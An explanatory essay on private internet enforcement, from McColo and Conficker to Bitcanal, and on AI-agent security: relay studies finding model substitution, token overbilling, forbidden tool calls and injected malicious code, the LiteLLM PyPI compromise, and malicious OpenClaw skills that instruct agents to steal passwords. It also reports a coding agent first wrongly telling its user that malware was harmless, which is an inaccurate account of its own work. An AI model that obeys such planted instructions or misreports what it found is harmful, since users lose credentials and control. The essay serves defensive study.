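Researchers had been collecting evidence against McColo for years. Project Honey Pot, which plants decoy email addresses on websites, linked more than 30 million spam messages since June 2006 to address-harvesting programs at McColo. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses involved in spam, writes in *Another one bytes the dust* that it had warned about McColo for several years. In November 2008, Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* took the researchers' findings to McColo's two carriers, Hurricane Electric and Global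 Crossing. Hurricane Electric cut McColo off within an hour of looking into the matter, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. McColo was offline by about 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 11.

Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs (2008), in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, that his company had previously had "no compelling overall picture". It checked blocklists for its customers' addresses, but the servers at McColo didn't send the spam themselves, so the lists would not have flagged them. Ng also said that reading customers' traffic would be illegal. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, did not believe the carriers had been unaware. He compared them to a motel owner who rents rooms by the hour and is shocked when the police arrive. Publicity probably mattered as well as evidence, since a carrier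 that ignored a reporter would have had to explain itself in the newspaper.

Krebs reported that spam fell by at least 65% worldwide after McColo was disconnected, and Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted only the spam that had got past their first filters. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider had rejected as many as 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the disconnection, and rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards.

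McColo was back online on Saturday, November 15, through a reseller that connected it to the carrier Telia. Telia soon ended the service, but the security firm FireEye estimated that the criminals running the Rustock botnet had by then regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of its roughly 100,000 computers. Other control servers moved to Russia.

The fall in spam lasted about four months. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, put the drop at 70% and the rise since then at 156%, which implies that spam was back to about three-quarters of its old level. It had fully recovered by the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). Spam recovered faster after later disconnections. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that it recovered in under a month after carriers cut off the host 3FN, and in two days after they cut off Real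 Host. Google suspected that spammers had learned not to depend on a single host.

The day after the shutdown, one operator objected in *McColo*, a message to the NANOG mailing list (Hinckley, 2008). He pointed out that the infected computers were still infected and the people who controlled them were still free, and he worried that the carriers might have ruined a police investigation. A federal official told Krebs that there had been an investigation, but that it was hard to prove McColo's complicity to a jury.

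### Conficker, 2009

Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, was designed not to depend on a host like McColo. Each day, every infected computer generated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. Its author needed to register only one of those names to send new instructions. But researchers who had decoded the worm could also generate the list and register the names first.

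FireEye had already tried this against Srizbi, one of the botnets cut off by McColo's disconnection. FireEye ran out of money after about two weeks and the botnet's owners regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. To avoid the same problem with Conficker, Microsoft and the registry company Neustar asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, for free registrations. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed to waive its fees.

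At first only a few organizations had to cooperate. The domain names generated by the Conficker worm had eight possible endings, and three companies managed five of them, including .com and .org. China's registry, which managed .cn, quickly agreed to cooperate. Many of the people involved met at a conference in Atlanta on February 3 and 4, 2009. When they announced the Conficker Working Group on February 12, they had registered every name the worm would generate for the next ten days.

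The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, under the endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to contact all those registries. Some said they needed a court order to block a name somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most agreed to help, and the group blocked every name on April 1. But the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, which no registry could prevent. A week later the author used this channel to install fake antivirus software.

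The members were mostly volunteers who already knew one another. Besides wanting to stop the worm, they had motives such as publicity, professional contacts and access to data about infected computers. Nobody could give them orders. One member called the group a "coalition of the willing" whose members would quit if anyone tried to force them. Most had other jobs, and in March they failed to register two or three names in time. This helped the new version spread, and it reached nearly a million computers.

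The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, who also reviewed a draft of its report. Nearly everyone it interviewed thought the effort had kept the botnet's author from launching a major attack. This is difficult to confirm, and the report acknowledges that the author did not seem to have tried very hard. The members were much harsher about the cleanup, which one called an "absolute failure". At least five million computers were still infected, so the members had to keep blocking domain names every day, with no end in sight. Some country registries eventually stopped helping with the newer version.

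### Bitcanal, 2018

Bitcanal was a Portuguese company that repeatedly announced routes to other organizations' addresses. In 2014 it hijacked a block of addresses belonging to the Texas attorney general. Spamhaus' *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* counts 103 listings related to the company, dating back to 2014.

On June 25, 2018, Ronald Guilmette, an independent researcher, described Bitcanal's latest hijacks on the NANOG mailing list. In his subject line, he called the company a "hijack factory, courtesy of Cogent, GTT, and Level3", three large carriers. Snijders (2018), in *AS3266*, replied that one could ask the same question of internet exchange points, where many networks connect directly. Guilmette (2018), in *AS3266*, answered that at least one exchange had removed Bitcanal the year before, after Spamhaus pressed it to.

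GTT and Cogent soon ended their service. Bitcanal moved to the Belgian carrier BICS, which dropped it within days after learning of Bitcanal's reputation. Three of Bitcanal's prefixes then appeared behind a German company, Meerfarbig, which also disconnected them. Other operators tracked these moves in public routing data. In *AS3266*, Paseka (2018) told the mailing list on July 6 that Bitcanal's connections at the London and French exchanges had stopped responding. Madory's account for APNIC, *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018), says that removing Bitcanal from the London and Amsterdam exchanges took "behind-the-scenes coordination".

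Hurricane Electric ended its connection on July 9. The Portuguese carrier IP Telecom followed at 11:40 UTC on July 10, fifteen days after Guilmette's message, which effectively cut Bitcanal off. Bitcanal's owner had expressed shock and surprise when KrebsOnSecurity (2018) contacted him a few days earlier. The disconnection was not quite complete, because one of Routed Solutions' prefixes returned through another provider. Routed Solutions was nominally a customer of Bitcanal but had Bitcanal as its administrative contact, and it had lost its service earlier, when the international carriers dropped Bitcanal.

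The case against Bitcanal was easier to check than the case against McColo, because hijacked routes appear in public records and anyone could see which companies still carried them. Each disconnection also drew more attention to the remaining carriers. Still, Bitcanal's record had been public for years, and the carriers acted only after a message named them. The exchange points were slower to act, and several that Madory's contacts approached kept no records they could use to verify a complaint. The German exchange DE-CIX had reportedly expelled Bitcanal in 2017, but few people knew. Madory suggests that other exchanges might have acted sooner if the expulsion had been widely known.

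### Blocklists and graduated pressure

Most abuse never leads to a campaign like these. *The Role of Norms in Internet Security* (Sowell, 2018) reports that at least 90% of email is unwanted. Mailbox providers stop most of it before users see it. Many of them rely on blocklists, whose publishers combine reports from mailbox providers around the world with data from their own decoy addresses. When the same kind of abuse keeps coming from one network, the publisher adds it to the list. Mailbox providers, not the publisher, do the blocking, and each decides whether to follow the list. When many do, the listed network's mail stops arriving.

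A newcomer to bulk email may not know that there are rules until it is listed. The publisher removes the listing once the newcomer has dealt with the source of the abuse. Companies with a good record of fixing problems often get a private warning instead of a listing. If a company keeps taking on abusive customers, the publisher lists more and more of its addresses, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. These customers complain or leave, which gives the company a financial reason to act.

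Sowell acknowledges that this can backfire. A company that loses its legitimate customers is left with only abusive ones, and may become a haven for them. At that point, blocklist publishers turn to the police, who can seize equipment and arrest people. Sowell cites several cases where this worked, including the operation against the Avalanche criminal network, but says such cooperation often depends on circumstances.

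### MANRS

Operators have also tried to write down what they expect of one another. Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) is an industry program whose members promise to register their prefixes in a trusted database and to stop false routes from spreading. *Mind Your MANRS*, by Testart, Fontugne and colleagues, was the first independent study of whether members do so. In May 2022, more than 95% of member networks met the registration requirement and more than 83% met the filtering requirement. Members were more likely than other networks to follow these practices.

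Most lapses in filtering were small. CAIDA (2023), an internet research center that took part in the study, reports that among members that failed the filtering test, 95.2% of the address space they passed on from other members was properly registered. But the comparison with non-members does not show that joining changes behavior, because careful networks may be more likely to join.

Outsiders also have difficulty catching a member that breaks its promise to filter out false routes. If a tester announces a false route and it doesn't appear beyond a member's network, the member may have rejected it, or another network along the way may have. SIDN Labs' *MANRS+*, a study of whether a stricter version of the program could test compliance, concludes that the tester needs a direct BGP connection to the member.

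### Where the operators' power comes from

Mathew (2016), in *The myth of the decentralised internet*, argues that the internet's operators were never a flat community with nobody in charge, although they are often described that way. The ARPANET, the internet's first predecessor, had routers that chose paths independently, but one company managed them all. Its successor, the NSFNET, had a central database of permitted routes, and its backbone rejected any route announcement that did not match the database.

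This check was lost when private companies took over in 1995. A replacement database existed, but nobody could require networks to use it, and some kept their routes out of it so that competitors would not learn who their customers were. A few dozen large networks came to hold the central positions. Mathew calls the result "distributed", meaning that the internet has several centers of power, each with its own function. Personal trust among the engineers who run the large networks holds these centers together. The engineers meet at operators' conferences and call one another when something breaks.

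The three cases mostly support this view. Two carriers took McColo offline, and three registry companies controlled most of the domain endings that Conficker first used. In Bitcanal's case, public pressure worked alongside private contacts. Mathew's main concern is accountability. People who believe that the internet has no centers of power will not ask who controls the ones that exist, and governments or companies may capture them unnoticed.

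Sowell gives a more favorable account of these operators in *Finding order in a contentious Internet* (2015). He argues that they could act within hours against Pakistan Telecom's false YouTube route because they already had recognized duties to one another and institutions that upheld them. He therefore rejects the popular idea that the internet spontaneously "repaired itself." In his view, operators earn authority by being right about how the network works. They argue over rules until experts from competing companies reach a rough consensus, and they change the rules when conditions change. He thinks governments lack the operational knowledge to replace them.

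Operators have this authority only on questions of keeping the network running. Sowell thinks their common interest has so far matched the public interest, but that nothing guarantees it will continue to. He also doubts that their institutions have the resources to handle a failure of the whole routing system, and concludes that operators and governments will need each other.

### Mistakes, appeals and politics

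Private enforcement sometimes harms the owners of legitimate domain names. The Conficker Working Group blocked a few legitimate websites because their names were on the worm's list. The Rendon Group reports that the Working Group restored them promptly after the owners complained. By some accounts, China's registry also took over names that already had owners without investigating first. The worm could also harm a legitimate site that nobody had blocked. One name on the list for March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed the site if the airline had not redirected the traffic.

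The owners of the blocked sites had to appeal to the same group that had blocked them. McColo had no independent body to appeal to either, and no prosecutor had charged it with a crime when it was disconnected. In *BGP and the Rule of Custom*, DeLisle compares rules written into software, rules from a central authority and rules that networks enforce among themselves. He considers the last kind the most humane, because people can use judgment, but also "very unfair" and open to abuse. He argues that those who hold such power should at least use it transparently. The NANOG thread on Bitcanal partly met this standard, but the private talks with the exchanges did not.

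The same method can remove a site for what people write on it. In July 2022, KrebsOnSecurity (2022) asked Psychz Networks, a provider in Los Angeles, whether it knew that it was the only link to the wider internet for 8kun, a message board popular with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Psychz dropped the board's hosting company within days. 8kun had also lost its service in 2020 and moved to a Russian host.

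Operators have been much less willing to let the bodies that allocate names and addresses punish anyone. In a RIPE discussion of abuse, one participant wrote that some proposals drew reactions like those to "capital punishment". They added that taking back an address allocation could feel much like a hijack to a routing engineer.

After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, such as .ru, and asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members. Both refused in March 2022. ICANN replied that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. RIPE NCC said that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication. ICANN had earlier helped the Conficker Working Group block millions of domain names, but almost everyone involved in that case agreed that the worm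 threatened the network itself. There was no such agreement about disconnecting a country, which would also have cut off many people who had no part in the war.

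## Routers between users and AI models: what was measured and who stopped a compromise

When operators pressed carriers to drop Bitcanal, anyone could look up its hijacked routes in public records. There is no comparable record of what AI relays do with the requests they carry, so researchers have to open accounts, send test requests and examine the responses.

### What a relay can see and change

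A developer who uses a relay gives her software the relay's address instead of the model provider's. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the traffic between her and the relay, or between the relay and the provider, but the relay itself has the full text. A certificate proves that she reached the relay she chose, but not that the relay passed on the provider's answer unchanged.

The text includes her prompts, the files her agent has read and any passwords in them. If she is using an agent, the answers also contain tool calls, which are instructions that her software carries out, such as installing a program. A relay can alter a tool call without changing the explanation next to it. It can also send her request to a cheaper model, add its own instructions, or report more tokens than the provider counted.

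Relays also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on relay research, describes a developer who buys from a small reseller, which buys from a larger one, which goes through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All of them can read and change the text, but the developer knows only about the first reseller.

### Twenty relays compared with the official services

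In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sell access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged clearly less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked the relay and the official service each question five times and compared their shares of correct answers. They flagged a relay if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

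The first round flagged seven of the ten cheap relays for at least one model, and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap this wide would still turn up about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The link with price is only suggestive, also because the sample was not random and the researchers enlarged it after seeing results from a pilot with cheap relays. Some of the individual differences were very large. One cheap relay got 41% of the Opus 5 questions right, while the official service got all of them right.

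The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price had matched Astra in the first round but scored 25 percentage points below it in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not been awarded yet. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

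The researchers also tested whether relays respected limits on tools by offering a dummy tool and instructing the model not to call it. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 calls to it anyway, 24 of them from a single relay. The official services never did this, and neither did any relay in the second round. The researchers didn't execute the calls, but an agent that runs every call it receives would have. The researchers recommend that the user's own software reject any tool call it did not permit.

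Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question to Astra, the official service counted 36 input tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. At six relays, the researchers could check the reported tokens against the change in their account balance, and the two matched to the cent. Only one of these six was among the five with large surpluses, and it charged customers for the extra tokens. At that relay's listed prices, the input for the Astra question cost about 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost, though less than a tenth of a cent.

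### What the customer cannot establish

A lower score does not show which model answered, because the relay may have substituted a cheaper model or given the right one different instructions. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Opus 5 got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 of 40 when told to decline questions it could not answer. A relay might lower the score just as much by adding an instruction for an innocent reason.

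A good score doesn't rule out substitution either. The researchers simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and their test flagged the relay only 4% of the time. The test detected weaker substitutes much more often.

The surplus tokens could mean that the relay adds about 4,200 tokens of hidden instructions to every request, or that it counts tokens differently. The forbidden tool calls could have come from the relay, from another relay behind it, or from the service that ran the model. When several intermediaries handle a request, the customer can detect a change without learning who made it.

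A customer with an official account for comparison can therefore notice a problem but can't trace it. Other customers can't act on these results, because Wu and colleagues did not name the relays. They could not show that any particular relay had broken its terms, and some differences may be part of a service that the relay describes openly. Public pressure worked against Bitcanal, but it can't be directed at relays that haven't been named.

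### Malicious relays in the cheapest part of the market

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate abuse. They bought access to 28 relays from online marketplaces such as Taobao and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated test environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched what it did.

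Nine relays, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Two of the nine did so only under certain conditions, so a short test could easily miss it. Seventeen relays used cloud login details that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses for inserted code and confirmed no cases. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different relays in different ways. The relays in the later study had public prices and English-language websites and accepted cards or PayPal, while most of those in the earlier study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests containing no credentials, which would not have triggered a relay that attacks only valuable targets. Their method also could not detect a relay that copies secrets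 without changing anything.

A small sample can also miss relays that insert code. About 2% of the relays that Liu and colleagues tested did so. Even if the same share of all relays on the market did, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two times in three.

An honest but careless operator can expose its customers to the same dangers. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic began to pass through them, including 440 coding sessions containing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user first, so whoever controlled the relay could have controlled those commands.

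Users have only partial defenses. In a laboratory test, a filter that allowed downloads only from approved sources stopped every ordinary attack, but an attacker who knew about the filter could always get around it. Fu and colleagues found that safeguards on the user's side reduce the risk but do not restore control. They argue that providers should guarantee the integrity of their output.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 24, 2026

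A company can avoid outside relays by running its own router. Many use LiteLLM, a free program that Fu and colleagues call the dominant open-source router. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software from which programmers can install it. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner the project used on its code. The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

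Accounts differ on how long these versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. An early analysis, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads.

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI has the server records. It also fits FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, a log of the attack's discovery by a company engineer. The engineer downloaded a malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM advised everyone who had installed the program before 16:00 to check their systems, so users who relied on its notice would still have been warned.

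The later events in this timeline come from Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload the first malicious version | LiteLLM |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload the second | FutureSearch |
| 10:58 | A tool on the laptop of FutureSearch engineer Callum McMahon installs the second version automatically | FutureSearch |
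| 11:09 | McMahon restarts the frozen laptop | FutureSearch |
| 11:40 | McMahon identifies the malware with the help of a coding agent | FutureSearch |
| 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload | PyPI |
| 12:04 | McMahon shares a public warning | FutureSearch |
| About 12:44 | Bots flood the public discussion, and someone closes it from a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen account | Snyk |
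| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload | PyPI |
| 15:09 | LiteLLM's maintainers confirm that they have replaced their keys | Snyk |
| 15:27 | PyPI lifts the quarantine after the deletion of the malicious versions | Snyk |

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

McMahon's company only used LiteLLM, and McMahon noticed the attack because the malware kept starting new copies of itself until the laptop froze. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a bug in the malware. Without it, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

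McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent first attributed the problem to a runaway session of its own and told McMahon that the suspicious code was not malware. McMahon kept asking, and 27 minutes in, the agent found the malicious file. It then explained what the file did and whom to contact. PyPI received 13 reports from users.

LiteLLM's maintainers could normally have removed the bad versions themselves, but the attackers controlled a maintainer's account. PyPI, a gatekeeper for Python software much as browser makers are for web certificates, could act without them. Its administrators can quarantine a project, which prevents people from easily installing it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). A quarantine covers the whole project, so it also blocked LiteLLM's safe versions for more than two hours.

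PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who works with volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. They handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours. LiteLLM was quarantined 72 minutes after the first report, which was fast by that standard.

### What the quarantine could not undo

Blocking new downloads did not help computers that already had a malicious version. That version tried to install a second, hidden program that would let the attackers return. The keys it had stolen would keep working until their owners replaced them.

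Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, forwarded the official advisory to a security mailing list. It advised anyone who had run a malicious version to treat every credential that version could reach as exposed, replace them all and check the system for changes, none of which PyPI could do for them.

Many users may not have known that they had LiteLLM installed. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that install LiteLLM as a component, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. McMahon's laptop had received a malicious version through such a package.

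The stolen keys could also help the attackers publish malicious versions of other software. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers compromise one project, steal keys from the developers who install it, and use those keys to compromise the next. The attacks on LiteLLM and a second PyPI project, telnyx, both began with Trivy.

### Waiting before installing, and trusted reporters

PyPI recommends that developers set their installation tools to ignore very recent package versions, such as those less than three days old, a practice it calls a cooldown. PyPI blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM within three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have protected any developer who used one.

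A cooldown also delays security fixes, so developers need a way to let urgent ones through. A more basic weakness is that somebody has to find the malware during the wait. McMahon found it by accidentally installing it. If everyone had been waiting, discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new uploads, and they might not have caught it within three days.

Developers can also fix the exact versions their software uses. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. LiteLLM's official packaged router used fixed versions and was unaffected. But fixing versions in one place is not enough. FutureSearch had fixed them in its own code, but the malware arrived through a separate tool that McMahon's code editor ran.

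PyPI later stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*. This prevents an attacker with stolen credentials from adding a malicious file to an old release that developers already trust. The rule would not have stopped the LiteLLM attackers, who published new versions.

Both LiteLLM and telnyx have since changed how they publish releases. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project's automated build service receives a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. FutureSearch argues this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. It would certainly have made the attack harder, but LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through a scanner in its build process, and an attacker who controls that process may still be able to publish through it.

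To respond faster, PyPI gives extra weight to malware reports from people with a good record. When the reports on a project carry enough weight, PyPI's software quarantines it without waiting for an administrator. PyPI stopped the telnyx attack this way, but more slowly than it quarantined LiteLLM.

| | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, by an administrator | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
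| telnyx, automatic | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Two cases are too few to show which method is generally faster, and reports about a less popular package probably arrive more slowly. Automatic quarantine should help most when no administrator is available. It can't shorten the time before the first report, which made up about half of the exposure in both cases.

Enough false reports could also take a legitimate project offline. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that PyPI shows its reporting button only to logged-in users, partly to prevent abuse. The LiteLLM attackers had hundreds of bot accounts on GitHub, so a system that only counted reports would be easy to manipulate. Giving more weight to known reporters makes manipulation harder, but PyPI then has to choose those reporters well.

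### Relays sealed in verified hardware

None of these measures helps a customer whose relay is dishonest. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a relay whose operator can't read or change what passes through it. The relay program runs in a sealed area, available on some computers, that even the computer's owner can't look into. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program, so a distant user can check exactly which program is running.

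The operator publishes the code of a small forwarding program. The customer, or a coding agent working for her, reviews the code and builds the program to obtain the expected fingerprint. At the start of each session, software on her computer fetches the signed fingerprint from the relay and sends her requests only if it matches. The sealed program then decrypts her requests, forwards them unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answers unchanged. The operator's ordinary software handles logins and billing and chooses which provider account to use, but it never receives the text.

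In tests, this design blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including rewritten tool calls and the theft of secrets. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, compared with about a second for the model's answer. The sealed program has only 851 lines of code. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

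The design would also settle some of the questions Wu and colleagues had to leave open. The provider would receive the customer's request as she wrote it, including the name of the model, and she would receive the provider's own token count. The operator could still overcharge her, but she would have evidence of it.

The operator of a sealed relay still sees the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can reconstruct text from such data. They assume the provider is honest and leave out physical attacks on the hardware. A sealed relay also would not have protected the developers whose own computers installed the malicious LiteLLM.

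For an unowned network, a bigger limitation is that the sealed program only forwards requests. Company A's router in the Lisbon booking has to understand a request to choose a specialist for it. An operator could put the software that does this in the sealed area too, but customers would then have much more code to review. A comparable gateway that does more of its work inside the sealed area has 10,434 lines, against 1,236 for this design, counted the same way. The prototype also covers only one relay, and in a longer chain every relay that handles the text would need the same protection.

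Alternatively, providers could sign their answers. The customer could then check that a tool call was genuine, no matter how many relays it passed through. Similar signatures could cover work that passes through several agents. Liu and colleagues proposed this in April 2026 and knew of no major provider that offered it. Even with signatures, relays could still read requests and any passwords in them.

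Both solutions depend on parties that may have little reason to adopt them. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defenses have to suit the interests of users, relays and providers, and that detecting bad relays is not enough. A relay that makes money by substituting cheaper models will not seal itself voluntarily. Customers could insist on sealing, but many chose their relay for its low price. A large provider could refuse to serve unsealed relays, at the risk of losing the business they bring. It would first need a way to recognize sealed relays, because in this design their requests look like any others.

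## Moltbook and OpenClaw: an open population of AI agents

In early 2026, many people began running their own AI agents and letting them install add-ons and read posts written by strangers. Most used OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, sends prompts to a language model the user chooses, and takes instructions through a messaging app. Users can give it access to their email, calendar, files and passwords.

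An OpenClaw user teaches her agent a new task by adding a skill, a folder of written instructions that may also contain program code. Anyone can publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Moltbook is a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on January 28, 2026. Agents, most of them running OpenClaw, post, comment and vote there, and the site's rules allow humans only to watch.

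### Who owns each part

Each project began under one person's control and had moved to a larger organization by the summer. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would turn OpenClaw into a foundation. Red Hat, a founding member, dates the foundation's announcement to July. The foundation is a US nonprofit whose donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. According to OpenClaw, Steinberger still "keeps making the calls". The Chinese company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub.

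Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, for its AI lab. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026), Meta praised how Moltbook connects agents through an "always-on directory".

| Part | In January 2026 | In late 2026 | What its owner can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's program | Steinberger and volunteers | OpenClaw Foundation, with Steinberger in charge | Flaws in future versions |
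| ClawHub | The OpenClaw project | The OpenClaw project | New downloads of a skill |
| Moltbook | Schlicht | Meta | Posts and accounts on the site |
| The models | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others | The same | A customer's access to the model |
| Each agent | The person who runs it | The same | That agent |

No owner can stop the whole population of agents. OpenClaw's license lets anyone copy and change the program, so the foundation can't recall it. If Meta closed Moltbook, the agents would keep running on their owners' computers. Reid and colleagues expect failures in open environments like this one to appear "at population scale", and they expect any governance to come from several separate bodies.

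### Malicious skills

A malicious skill can contain harmful code, or it can instruct the agent in plain language to find its user's passwords and send them to the attacker. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an early campaign on ClawHub that used both methods. The attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular ones and inflated the skills' download counts and ratings. To publish, they needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub did not verify their identities, so nobody could distinguish them from honest newcomers in advance.

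Outside security firms found the campaign. On February 1, Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, and gave the registry a list. By February 16, Koi's count had reached 824 out of more than 10,700. Another security team, Antiy CERT, had already attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5, and one of those accounts had published 677. The teams evidently counted differently, but a registry could quickly remove twelve accounts once it knew which they were.

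ClawHub responded within days, adding a feature for user reports on February 2 or 3, according to Secure Blink. By February 9, the registry was sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). VirusTotal also uses a language model to read the whole skill and describe what it does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills with a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones and rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned users that a skill written to mislead an agent in ordinary language might still pass.

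Some malicious skills did pass. *MalSkills* (2026) identified 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks, including ClawHub. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 among the 66,157 skills that ClawHub listed on April 20, more than two months after the scanning began. By July 15 only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, all labeled malicious or suspicious. Registry maintainers removed all 157 malicious skills confirmed in an earlier study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). These figures suggest that registries do remove malicious skills, but they don't show how long each skill was available or how many people installed it. Removing a skill from a registry also leaves installed copies in place, as PyPI's quarantine of LiteLLM did.

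The scanners are also unreliable. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the three that ClawHub uses and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had scanned. Two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts and judged that 69 needed human review. When Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which they drew the sample, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed review and the worst caught 22%. The test was stricter than a search for malware, because a skill could need review for a privacy or financial risk without being malicious. Those 276 skills were also too few and too unusual to give rates for the whole registry.

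Other users provide little additional oversight. In June, 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings had neither a star nor a comment, while 85% of those that Xiong and Zhang could read contained text suggesting that the skill used powerful functions, such as running commands or reading credentials. Outsiders also lost some of the records they need when the registry's public history of changes and the text of user comments became unavailable during the study. Certificate issuers, by contrast, cannot keep their records private, because browsers reject certificates that are missing from the public logs.

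### Exposed data

Three days after Moltbook opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to its database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such keys are harmless if the database limits what their holders may do, but Moltbook had set no limits. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, and could take over any account. Schlicht had said that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had AI write it instead.

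Wiz contacted him at 21:48 UTC on January 31. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the login tokens, and a second, at 00:13, protected the messages. At 00:31 Wiz's researchers found they could still edit any post, and Moltbook blocked this 13 minutes later. They then found more exposed tables, and the last fix was at 01:00, just over three hours after first contact. Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside researcher, had independently found the same flaw, and OpenClaw soon made him its lead security adviser.

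This was quick because one person controlled the database and answered his messages. Even so, his first repair would have left every post open to tampering if Wiz had not kept testing. Moltbook also went offline temporarily and reset all the agents' keys, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. But some of the private messages contained keys to OpenAI's services, which Moltbook could not reset. The keys' owners had to replace them, but first they had to learn that their agents had sent them.

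### Fabricated identities

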